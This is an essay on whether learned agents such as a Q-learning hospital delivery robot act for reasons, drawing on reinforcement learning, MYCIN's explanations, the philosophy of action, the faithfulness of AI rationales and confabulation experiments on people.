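# Reasons and justifications for the actions of learned agents that state none

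## What are we asking for when we ask a learned agent why it acted?

A learned agent is a computer system that chooses its actions with a function it acquired through training, instead of following rules that somebody wrote, as older programs did. Recent chess and Go programs are learned agents, as are many robot controllers and the language models that companies now let operate browsers and write code. People who use such a system, or who have to answer for it, often want to know why it acted as it did. They could ask a person, but a learned agent may be unable to answer because it was trained to output actions and not reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the problem this way: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

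Someone who asks why a learned agent acted may want the cause of the action, a defence of it, or the agent's own grounds for it. A good answer to one of these questions can be useless as an answer to another.

### How reward produces a policy

An agent's policy is the function that maps what it observes to the action it takes. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action, according to a scheme the designers chose. A training algorithm then changes the weights to increase the total reward.

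Training aims to maximise the return, which is the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the next one and so on, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Training therefore favours the quicker route, even without an instruction to be quick.

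A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return an agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, estimates these values by trial and error. The agent acts, collects a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and corrects its old estimate:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ]

The term "max Q(s′, a′)" is the value of the best action available in the new situation, and η sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Once the estimates are good, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that the estimates are guaranteed to converge to the optimal values if the agent explores enough. The guarantee is weaker in practice because, as *Reinforcement Learning* warns, Q-learning may diverge when a neural network approximates the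 values. A Q-value inside a real robot is therefore an estimate that can be wrong.

An agent trained in this way is model-free, which means its designers gave it neither a model of its environment nor a planning procedure. Model-based methods learn how the environment responds to actions, then use that to compute a policy or search ahead through possible futures. Other model-free methods skip Q-values and adjust the policy directly, making actions with high returns more probable. An agent trained with one of these methods may not have values for its options that one could print out.

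None of these procedures includes reasons for acting. The reward signal indicates how well things went, but not what made them go well. A policy can become very good at its task without containing any statement such as "left, because the other corridor is full of people".

### A delivery robot goes left

Suppose a delivery robot is carrying medicine through a hospital. At a junction, its network computes Q(left) = 7 and Q(right) = 6, and the robot goes left.

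The two values determine what a robot that always picks the highest-valued action will do, and they differ by one unit of expected return. Whether this margin matters depends on how the robot turns values into actions. A robot that always picks the highest value would still go left if the values were 6.01 and 6. Some agents instead choose at random, with probabilities that grow with the estimated values (Boltzmann exploration). In its simplest setting, this rule would send the robot left about 73 per cent of the time. The unit has no fixed meaning, because if the designers had multiplied every reward by ten, the values would be 70 and 60 and a robot that always picks the highest value would behave just as before.

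Several different causes could produce Q-values of 7 for left and 6 for right, and the values don't show which one did. The left corridor may be shorter. Perhaps the right one is usually crowded and the robot loses time there, or perhaps it was closed for building work during the weeks of training and has since reopened. Q(right) could even be low because the robot steers badly on that side, since a Q-value depends on the agent's own later actions as well as the state of the corridor.

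The information is lost in the update rule, which combines the reward and the value of the next state into one number. Suppose the robot's earlier estimate for left was 6. It took the left corridor, received a reward of −1 for the time spent, and reached a junction whose best option had a value of 10. With γ = 0.9 the experience was worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and with η = 0.5 the estimate moved halfway there, to 7. The crowd or the closed door affected the estimate only through that sum. An ordinary Q-value is a single total, though designers can keep somewhat more information by splitting it into parts, one for each kind of reward.

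### What MYCIN could print

The actions of earlier programs were easier to explain. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, advised doctors on drugs for meningitis and blood infections. It used IF–THEN rules obtained from experts, with a number on each conclusion for the strength of the evidence.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a session in which the program MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital and the user types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established, including the organism's shape and gram stain (a standard laboratory test), and prints RULE037, the rule it is trying to apply. Under this rule, if those facts hold and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism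 belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY brings up RULE003, which uses the category to find the organism's identity. The user can also type HOW to see where an established fact came from. MYCIN answers "You said so" for the gram stain and cites RULE027 for another fact.

This facility began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the research group saw that an English version would be useful to physicians. This works because the displayed rule is the one the program is running. MYCIN also recorded its goals, the rules it tried for each, and whether they succeeded. Doing the same for the delivery robot would mean printing its weights and the calculations that used them, which would be accurate but would help almost nobody.

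Still, MYCIN answered a narrower question than its users might have supposed. Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that WHY in MYCIN meant only "Why do you want this information?" One of his examples is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The reason for the rule is that the drug settles in developing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth, but MYCIN had no record of this anywhere. The program also could not explain why it considered one hypothesis before another, often because it simply tried its rules in numerical order. Clancey adds that physicians, too, very often cannot justify rules they believe and follow.

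### Reasons, explanations and justifications

Philosophers have terms for what MYCIN supplied and what it lacked. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moved the agent. A motivating reason is the consideration for which the agent acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her motivating reason would then not count in favour of the tax.

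Suppose a cleaner has just mopped the right corridor of the robot's hospital and the floor is slippery. That is a normative reason for the robot to go left, even if its camera cannot detect water. If the robot goes left without detecting the water, it does what the reason favours but does not act for that reason. It is much harder to say whether the robot has any motivating reason. The encyclopedia entry discusses an example, adapted from Warren Quinn, of a man who turns on radios out of a brute disposition and sees nothing to be said for doing so. He seems not to act for a reason, and a sceptic will say the same of the robot.

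Some facts explain an action without being reasons of either sort. The entry's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Suppose, similarly, that a reflection on the right shows up as an obstacle in the robot's camera input, and the robot turns left. No obstacle exists, so there is no normative reason to avoid one. The state of the network explains the turn. If the robot had a motivating reason, the best candidate would be the supposed obstacle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that motivating reasons are mental states as a minority view today. On the more common view, even someone who grants that robots act for reasons should look for the robot's reason in whatever the Q-value of 7 responds to in the corridor, not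 in the 7 itself.

An explanation is an account of why an action came about, and a justification is an account of why it was right or acceptable. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reasons for Action*, has an invented character, Galahad, whose project rests on false beliefs and crazy desires. The reasons he thinks he has explain what he does but don't justify any of it. An action can also have a justification that played no part in bringing it about. "Builders had closed the right corridor during training" may fully explain the robot's turn, while "the left corridor avoids the intensive care ward" justifies it. A hospital manager who hears only the justification may conclude that the robot will avoid intensive care wards elsewhere, which nothing in the explanation supports.

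### Faithful and plausible

Many systems now provide text about an agent's actions, produced either by a second model or by the agent itself. A rationale is a statement that offers a reason for an action, whoever produced it and whether or not it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of a rationale. It is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reports what actually produced the output.

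"The robot went left to avoid disturbing patients" is a plausible explanation, but it is unfaithful if the robot went left because a corridor was closed during training. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) mentions the opposite case, in which an explanation is accurate but stated as a long list of numerical features that no human can interpret. A printout of the robot's weights would be an example.

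It is easier to train for plausibility than for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator that learns from examples of explanations and writes its own after the decision is settled. Training makes its text resemble the examples, but nothing in the procedure ties the text to the decision. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case when something serious, such as legal responsibility, depends on it. That seems right for the robot too, because an investigator who gets a smooth sentence may stop looking, while one who gets a page of numbers knows that she has not understood the accident.

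We therefore can't test whether an account is faithful by whether it sounds right to a reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires a check that could refute the explanation, and cites one from earlier work, randomising the model's weights. If the text still mentions sleeping patients after the robot's weights are randomised, it was never describing the robot's network. The same paper follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An account that names the closed corridor but omits the robot's poor steering would be partly faithful.

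### Two senses of "deliberate"

Disputes about whether machines act deliberately often confuse two senses of the word. A deliberate action can be one done on purpose or one that follows deliberation, which means working out what to do by considering options or consequences, whether or not in words. In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) have the second sense in mind when they describe a capacity for resolving "through reflection, the question of what one is to do".

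A driver who brakes for a child acts on purpose, though she has no time to reflect. An agent can also deliberate and still end up somewhere by accident. For example, a robot might simulate two corridors, choose the left one, and then slide into the right one on a wet floor. The 2017 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* allows for the driver's case by describing a motivating reason as a premise in "the practical reasoning, if any" that leads to the action.

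The robot with the values 7 and 6 is an awkward case for the second sense. It compares two options, but only by their learned totals. It doesn't consider the consequences of either option when it chooses, because those consequences already shaped the totals during training. A model-based robot that simulates each route before it moves has a better claim to deliberate.

### Language, probes and interventions

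A language model becomes an agent when surrounding software carries out some of its output as actions, such as sending an email or running a command. Many of these models write a chain of thought, a text that comes before the answer or action. An office agent asked to book a room for eight people might write that room A holds six and room B holds ten, and then book room B. This text appears to state a reason, which the robot could not do, but it is still a rationale, and whether it reports what produced the booking has to be tested by experiment. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), for example, applies the distinction between plausible and faithful to chains of thought too.

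Researchers can use probes to examine the internal workings of an agent that writes nothing. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. To build one for the robot, an engineer would record the activations at several thousand junctions, label each junction by whether a person stood in the right corridor, and train the classifier to predict the label from the activations. If it succeeds at junctions not used in training, the activations carry that information. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers between 2016 and 2019 used probes to find many kinds of information in language networks, from syntactic categories to sentence length, and they caution against concluding too much from its presence alone. The robot's activations might reveal the colour of the walls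 just as clearly, even if that information has no effect on where the robot goes.

Causal interventions address that gap by changing an input or an internal activation and checking whether the action changes. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability research on language, makes the same distinction between correlations, which can show what a model encodes, and causal evidence, which is needed for a faithful account of why it made a particular prediction. For the robot, the engineer could edit the person out of the camera image. If Q(right) then rises from 6 to 8 and the robot turns right, the person made the difference. If Q(right) rises only to 6.5, the robot still goes left, and an experimenter who recorded only the action would wrongly conclude that the person had no influence. The engineer could also leave the image alone and overwrite the activations that the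 probe reads so that they match those of an empty corridor. If the robot then turned right, that would be evidence that the network uses the information the probe found. The evidence would be weaker if the overwritten activations formed a combination that never occurs in normal running, since the robot's behaviour in such a state may have little to do with how it ordinarily chooses.

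## Can an agent act for reasons without deliberating or stating them?

An engineer can test whether a person in a delivery robot's camera image affected its turn by editing the person out. This test doesn't settle whether the person was the robot's reason for turning, because something can influence an action without being a reason for it. Stiff fingers, for example, affect how a driver steers, but they aren't her reason for taking a bend wide. Philosophers of action have tried to explain what distinguishes reasons from mere influences. They mostly had people in mind, but they disagree about whether acting for a reason requires prior thought or words, so their answers also bear on agents that state no reasons.

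### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional if the question "Why?", asked to get a reason for acting, applies to it. A man who is asked why he is sawing a plank rejects the question if he answers that he didn't know he was sawing it, that the movement was involuntary, or that he only found out about it by watching himself. He doesn't reject it if he answers "No particular reason." Anscombe compares this to answering "None" when someone asks how much money is in your pocket, since that question still applies when the amount is zero.

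Whether the question applies depends on how the action is described. The man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith. "Why are you sawing?" then applies, but "Why are you sawing Smith's plank?" does not.

Anscombe did not conclude that only speakers could pass this test, even though it depends on what people say when asked. She remarked that we ask why a cat is crouching and creeping forward, and answer that it is stalking a bird, although the cat cannot express any thought or intention. She also denied that a person's practical reasoning must have run through his head before he acted. She thought Aristotle's account of such reasoning would usually be absurd as a description of actual mental processes, and that its interest lies in the order it describes in the action itself. For example, a man moves his arm to work a pump, and works the pump to fill a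 tank.

One could likewise ask why the robot went left and answer "to reach the ward". This answer is fair if the goal of reaching the ward guides the robot's behaviour, for example if the robot finds another route when a door is shut. But several goals can fit the same behaviour and the robot cannot correct a wrong guess, so computer scientists have looked for formal tests of what a system intends. The robot also has no obvious equivalent of the knowledge that Anscombe expects of people, who can usually say what they are doing without observing themselves.

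### Davidson's causes and the climber

Donald Davidson (1963), in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something, do it, and still not do it for that reason. Suppose a corrupt minister taxes sugary drinks to help her husband's company. She may know that the tax will reduce child obesity, and may even be glad of it, but reducing obesity is not her reason for the tax. Davidson's explanation is that one consideration caused her action and the other did not. On his account, a reason consists of an attitude in favour of some kind of action, such as wanting to help the company, and a belief that this action is of that kind. Someone acts for that reason only if the attitude and belief cause the action. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, adopts this condition and holds that the causal link is what makes an action explainable.

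Davidson himself saw that a reason can cause an action without the agent acting for that reason. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), he imagines a climber who holds another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief have caused the action they favour, but he did not let go intentionally or for a reason. Davidson concluded that a reason must cause the action in the right way, and he doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is.

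A robot could have the climber's problem. Suppose that a crowd in the right corridor produces such extreme activations that the software fails, and that the motors respond to any failure by turning left. The crowd then both causes the left turn and favours it. An engineer who edited the crowd out of the image would find that it made the difference. To show that the robot turned the right way by accident, she would have to move the crowd to the left corridor, where the same failure would send the robot into it. If a consideration is linked to an action in the right way, the action should change in the direction the consideration favours across a range of cases. The faulty robot fails this condition, though philosophers have invented stranger causal chains that would meet it.

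Davidson would not have accepted the robot as an agent with reasons in any case. He argued in *Rational Animals* (1982) that only creatures with language have beliefs, because believing something requires understanding that one could be mistaken about it. His causal condition does not depend on that argument, and many philosophers who attribute beliefs to animals accept the condition without accepting the argument.

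### The regress argument

In 2012 Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued that an agent can act for a reason without first deliberating. If so, the fact that the robot never thinks about what to do doesn't rule out its acting for a reason, as many people would say it does. Their argument starts from the fact that deliberating is itself something people do. The example of a woman considering a job offer shows how it works.

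1. Deliberation is a voluntary activity. The woman turns her mind to the salary, calls up what she knows about the commute, and at some point decides that she has thought enough.
2. People perform voluntary activities for reasons. She thinks about the salary because she has debts.
3. Suppose that nobody could do anything for a reason without first deliberating about whether to do it.
4. The woman would then have had to deliberate about whether to think about the salary. That deliberation would also be a voluntary activity, so she would have needed another one before it, and so on without end.
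5. Nobody can complete an endless series of deliberations, yet people do deliberate. The supposition in step 3 is therefore false.

Arpaly and Schroeder extend the argument to weaker versions of the supposition. A driver who brakes for a child may have deliberated about such cases when she learned to drive, but acting for a reason can't always depend on earlier deliberation, because a person's first deliberation was also done for reasons and had none before it. Appealing to merely possible deliberation doesn't solve the problem either. If the driver acts for a reason because she would have decided to brake had she thought about it, that imagined deliberation would also have to be done for reasons, and so would need a further imagined deliberation.

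Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that people must have processes, neither deliberative nor voluntary, through which they think and act for reasons. If these processes occur at the start of every deliberation, there is little reason to suppose they occur only there, and the two philosophers think such processes are everywhere. On this view, deliberation is a tool that helps people respond to reasons in difficult situations. Gilbert Ryle had used a similar regress argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that intelligent action always follows from consulting a rule.

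The first two steps are open to question. Much of deliberation is involuntary. The salary may simply occur to the woman while she is washing up, for example. A critic could say that the series ends there, with a thought she did not choose and had for no reason. This does stop the regress, but the critic has to say the same of everything that starts and steers a deliberation. The woman would then have no reason for returning to the salary and ignoring the colour of the office carpet, which is hard to believe.

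If the argument succeeds, an agent can act for reasons without deliberating, but it does not follow that the delivery robot does so. A thermostat does not deliberate either, so something else must distinguish the driver from the thermostat.

### Does the agent have to recognise the reason?

One candidate is that the driver takes the child to be a reason for braking. Christine Korsgaard is the best-known defender of this kind of view. As Dung explains in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, a philosophical account of which AI systems are agents, she requires an agent to be able to represent its reasons as reasons, which would let it reflect on them and approve or reject them. Singh, in *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, defends a related account of motivating reasons, in which the consideration someone acts for is one she represents as counting in favour of what she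 does. Such views easily explain why Quinn's man with the radios seems to have no reason for turning them on.

The regress argument refutes these views only if recognising a reason is a separate act, which the agent must perform for a reason before it does anything else. Recognition need not work that way, since the driver may see the child as something to brake for without reflecting first. Korsgaard's condition concerns what the driver is able to do, and the driver can reflect on her reason afterwards even if she had no time before. Korsgaard's disagreement with Arpaly and Schroeder is therefore about whether a creature that could never reflect on its motives acts for reasons at all. Her condition excludes many animals and perhaps small children, which some philosophers count against it.

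A Q-value does not obviously supply the missing attitude. The robot's network ranks left above right, but ranking two actions is not the same as representing some fact about the corridor as favouring one of them.

Other philosophers require much less. *Against Coercion* (2026) uses John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's idea of weak reasons-responsiveness. An agent is weakly responsive if, in at least one alternative scenario, its mechanism would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and the agent would act on it. According to the paper, current language models are arguably responsive to some extent. The robot may also qualify, since it would have gone right if a crowd had been standing on the left. But that depends on whether changing its output counts as "recognising" a reason, and Korsgaard would say it does not.

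Marchettoni (2025) argues in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* that an AI system can count as a rational agent if it can take part in giving and asking for reasons, however complicated its network is. He draws on Robert Brandom, who holds that a claim gets its meaning from what people may infer from it and what they may demand in its support. This standard would exclude the silent robot but could include an office agent that defends its choice of room when challenged. It relies heavily on what an agent says about itself, and experiments on people give some reason for caution about such statements.

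### People who misreport their reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected experiments in which people gave wrong accounts of what had influenced them. In one, researchers claiming to run a consumer survey laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had played a part.

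In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then named products of various kinds. Some had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon", which the researchers expected to make them think of Tide, an American detergent. Across all the products tested, such cues doubled the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Students who were asked to explain their answer tended to say that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

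Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people who explain their own behaviour often rely on common ideas about what causes such behaviour, without observing the cause in themselves. They cited studies in which outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants.

The stocking experiment shows less than people often claim. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks point out that shoppers may look along the row from left to right and settle on the last pair if it seems no worse than the others. Position would then determine the order in which they looked, but they wouldn't consider it when choosing. A shopper may also have honestly believed that the last pair was softer. That belief would be false, and the position of the stockings might explain it, but the supposed softness could still be her motivating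 reason, just as Desdemona's supposed infidelity was Othello's. The shopper was wrong about a cause of her choice, but she may not have been wrong about her reason.

Experiments on choice blindness avoid this difficulty. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. On three of the fifteen pairs each person saw, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time on 13 per cent of these trials. Including people who later claimed to have noticed something raised the figure to at most 26 per cent. Some of the others cited details that only the rejected face had. One man said that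 he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked was not wearing any.

The effect also appears with things people can taste. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) invited 180 supermarket customers to compare two jams or two teas and then sample their favourite again. Each jar had a compartment at both ends, so the experimenter could swap the samples by secretly turning the jars over. Customers detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed about half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit.

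The earrings cannot have caused the man's choice, because the woman he chose had none. His explanation did not report what moved him, yet he gave it as readily as a true one. So a stated reason does not prove that the speaker deliberated, or that the reason played any part in what he did. The experimenters did not show that people are usually wrong about their reasons, because they picked conditions in which error was likely, with slight preferences and a trick that nobody expects. Someone who books the larger room because eight people are coming can normally give that reason correctly.

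*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues against the common claim that human and automated decisions are equally opaque. It argues that people who give reasons for a decision often go on to regulate their own behaviour to fit those reasons. A manager who tells her staff that she promotes on experience may start to do so even if she did not before, because they can now hold her to it. A program that attaches explanations to a network's outputs does not change how the network will decide next time.

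### The case for giving machines reasons

Researchers in explainable AI, which develops methods for explaining the outputs of machine learning systems, often talk as if their methods revealed a system's reasons. Zerilli defends this way of talking in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. He argues that people affected by an automated decision mostly want to know whether it was justified. Officials and judges answer such questions by citing beliefs and desires, and nobody asks them for an account of their neurons. For example, a judge gave a lenient sentence because she believed that the offender was remorseful and she wanted to rehabilitate him.

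Zerilli relies on Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. It is far easier to predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules than by studying the physics of its circuits or the design of its program. Dennett counts anything that this strategy predicts well and in detail as an intentional system, and requires no further inner ingredient. Zerilli concludes that an explanation is often good enough to assess a decision if it has roughly the form of a belief and a desire and tracks how the system behaves, even if it is incomplete or unfaithful to the computation. He points out that people's inner workings are no easier to follow than those of neural networks.

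Two explanations can fit an agent's past behaviour equally well and still differ in ways that matter. "The robot prefers short routes" and "the robot avoids the right corridor" may predict the same turns for months, then differ once the hospital opens a shorter route through that corridor. Zerilli accepts that some situations call for deeper explanations than the intentional stance provides, and an upcoming change in the robot's surroundings seems to be one of them.

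Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith reach a similar conclusion by considering moral responsibility. In their example, a manager uses a system that ranks job applicants, and it places a Black woman outside the top three. If the ranking is unfair, they argue, somebody should be answerable for it. The developers often can't be, because many people contributed to the system and perhaps none of them could have foreseen this output. The system may even be the best that anyone could have built and still be biased in rare cases. They therefore want a person to make the final decision in many such situations, except where there is no time for it or little is at stake.

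Putting Herbert in charge is not enough, because people are directly responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. The argument relies on Anscombe's point about descriptions. Herbert knows that he is rejecting an applicant, but if he has no access to the grounds of the ranking, he can't know that he is discriminating against that applicant. His position is worse when he disagrees with the system. He had good but not conclusive reasons for placing April among his top three. The system may have information he lacks or have detected a pattern he missed, but it may also be wrong because of a bug or a bias of its own. Without an explanation, his choice between the two judgments is arbitrary.

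Baum and colleagues think that Herbert needs the system's reasons because he has to find out where he and the system disagree. They may disagree about a fact, such as how much experience April has, or about what the agreed facts favour. In one version of the case, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of her degree and also as evidence against her character. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but thinks that a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company. If he knew only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he could not tell which of these roles the bribe had played.

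This argument establishes that Herbert would be better off with the system's reasons, but not that the system has any. To show that it can have them, the authors offer what they call a functional picture, on which a consideration can favour an action from the agent's point of view without any awareness on the agent's part. Information counts as a system's motivating reason if it plays the appropriate role in determining the output. The authors admit that some systems may have no inner process that fits this description, but they say one could still construct good enough explanations by interpreting how such a system behaves. Those explanations would be plausible and useful, but we would need separate grounds for thinking them faithful.

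### Graff's objection

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) replies to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues. He divides accounts of motivating reasons into two families and argues that neither fits a machine learning system whose workings are hidden.

The first family of views, which includes Davidson's, identifies reasons through the causes of an action or the dispositions behind it. Graff objects that someone who acts for a reason takes a normative attitude to it, treating it as counting in favour of what she does. He does not deny that a network has internal causes, but it is unclear how the causal states of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude. The functional picture is meant to remove the need to show that they could. But if information counts as a reason because it helps to determine an output, then a temperature of 15 degrees is a thermostat's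 reason for turning on the heating. Baum and colleagues would have to say what more the appropriate role involves, or else accept that a machine has "reasons" only in a much weaker sense than a person does.

On interpretative accounts, a reason explanation makes sense of a decision by showing why it seemed good to the decision-maker. Whoever gives the explanation must therefore be able to answer further questions of the form "And why did that seem a good idea?" If a human recruiter says that she rejected April for lack of experience, one can ask why experience mattered and learn that the job involves running a large team. Such explanations require a decision-maker with recognisable beliefs and concerns. Graff holds that neither black-box models nor the methods that explain them meet this condition. He would call the outputs of these methods causal explanations, and he warns that talk of reasons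 may lead users to expect too much of a system and rely on it too heavily.

Zerilli's chess computer shows why the interpretative family is the harder case for Graff. A player can ask why the computer attacked the queen's defender, then why it wanted the queen, and get sensible answers until she reaches the goal of winning the game. A hiring system's goal is less clear. If its designer trained it to reproduce the rankings of past recruiters, it is hard to say whether it is "concerned" with good employees or with agreeing with recruiters. The disagreement may therefore be resolved differently for different systems, although Graff states his conclusion for black-box models in general.

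Graff goes further in *Decision-makers without Reasons*, his 2026 Utrecht University dissertation, where he finds that none of the main accounts of reasons convincingly settles whether AI systems have moral reasons. He proposes an alternative inspired by Ludwig Wittgenstein, on which present and foreseeable AI systems have no moral reasons because they do not share in the human "form of life". No experiment on a network's activations could overturn this claim. Graff does allow that, in some limited domains, a system might respond well to the morally relevant features of situations even without moral reasons.

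According to the programme of Utrecht University's workshop *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026), Schmidt presented joint work with Baum and Speith. They claim that explanations in terms of a system's practical reasons can be faithful descriptions of what drives its outputs, and need not be convenient fictions. This is a stronger claim than that of Zerilli, who was willing to do without faithfulness. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue for such explanations from the fact that people rely on AI systems for their good performance, and reply to four objections.

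The earlier work on responsibility suggests such an argument. A system that gives good recommendations across a wide range of situations must be responding to facts that really do favour them, since luck would not explain its success. This counts somewhat against the idea that reasons never enter into what a network does. But a system can also succeed by responding to something that merely accompanies the relevant fact. The delivery robot might do well for years by avoiding corridors with yellow floors, if those corridors happen to be the busy ones. Graff could also grant that the robot responds to exactly the right facts and still deny that it treats them as favouring anything. The two sides could agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about its reasons, because one side requires only the right kind of responsiveness and the other also requires an attitude.

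### Agency in several dimensions

Some philosophers assess agency along several dimensions instead of giving a single verdict on whether a system is an agent. Dung uses five: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (how much the system affects the world without help), planning, and intentionality, by which he means the ability to act for reasons. A system can score high on some of these dimensions and lack another entirely.

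The delivery robot is an agent to a fair degree on this account. It seeks out the same end from many starting points, starts its own movements, and changes the physical world. It also has a minimal form of planning, because training on the total future reward has led it to take steps that are rewarded only later. Dung requires what psychologists call goal-directed control for a higher degree of goal-directedness. A system with such control separately represents how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and calculates the value of each action from the two. In habitual control, the system has learned only the values of the actions themselves. The values 7 and 6 are habitual in this sense.

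Patrick Butlin has argued that model-based reinforcement learning systems, which have both kinds of representation, act for reasons. They represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and they act on those facts. Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control. The traditional idea of acting for reasons requires mental states that belong to the agent as a whole; otherwise the brain's unnoticed calculations about how to move an arm would count too. He therefore asks for beliefs, though they need not match human beliefs exactly. The system needs states that carry information separately from what it wants, that it can combine freely with one another, and that it revises in the light of new evidence. It must also be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. Dung claims that these abilities together are enough for acting for reasons, whether or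 not the system is conscious, but he leaves open whether they are all necessary. Butlin and Dung agree about what a model-based robot computes but disagree about whether that counts as acting for reasons.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They say more sophisticated agents have additional capacities, including self-reflection and communication. On this scale, a sponge larva that swims towards light and a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room both have some claim to agency. They define expectation as the ability to assign expected values to the available behaviours, and decision-making as the ability to select one of those behaviours, on that basis or another. The delivery robot has both capacities,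 but neither requires what Dung's distinction picks out, because a robot can assign an expected value to going left without representing anything that would happen there.

### What would count as evidence of deliberation

No measurement will settle whether acting for a reason requires reflection or a shared form of life, but deliberation is easier to investigate. Three conditions would together make a good case that an agent deliberated, and none involves words or awareness.

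The agent must represent outcomes. Before the robot turns, its network should carry information about what would happen if it went left and if it went right. Information about the present state of the corridors is not enough, and neither is a value for each action. A probe could provide evidence of this if it could read, from the activations, where each route would take the robot, including the route it then rejects.

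Psychologists have a behavioural test for the same thing. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they made the rats averse to that food by following it with an injection that caused illness. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less. No food came out during this test, so the rats could not have learned there that pressing now led to something bad. They must have connected the lever with that particular food. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing, as one would expect of a habit. An engineer could try something similar by letting the robot discover, on an errand elsewhere, that the lift at the end of the left corridor is out of order. If the robot turns right at the next opportunity, without first making a wasted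 trip to the lift, it has probably used knowledge of where the left corridor leads. The engineer would have to make sure that training had not already taught the robot to turn right whenever a lift is broken.

The agent must also use these outcomes to compare its options. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) observes that intentional explanations already attribute to an agent several options and a mechanism for choosing one of them. Comparing options does not require the human power to do a thing or refrain from it. According to a remark in the interview *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (2025), current AI systems plausibly lack this power, and are more like a glass that breaks whenever something strikes it. Some would object that a robot with fixed weights has no real options, because the same image always produces the same turn. But a chess program that always plays the same move in the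 same position may still have examined forty others. Evidence of comparison would be that the value of going left falls when the represented outcome of going left gets worse, and that the choice depends on how that value compares with the value of going right.

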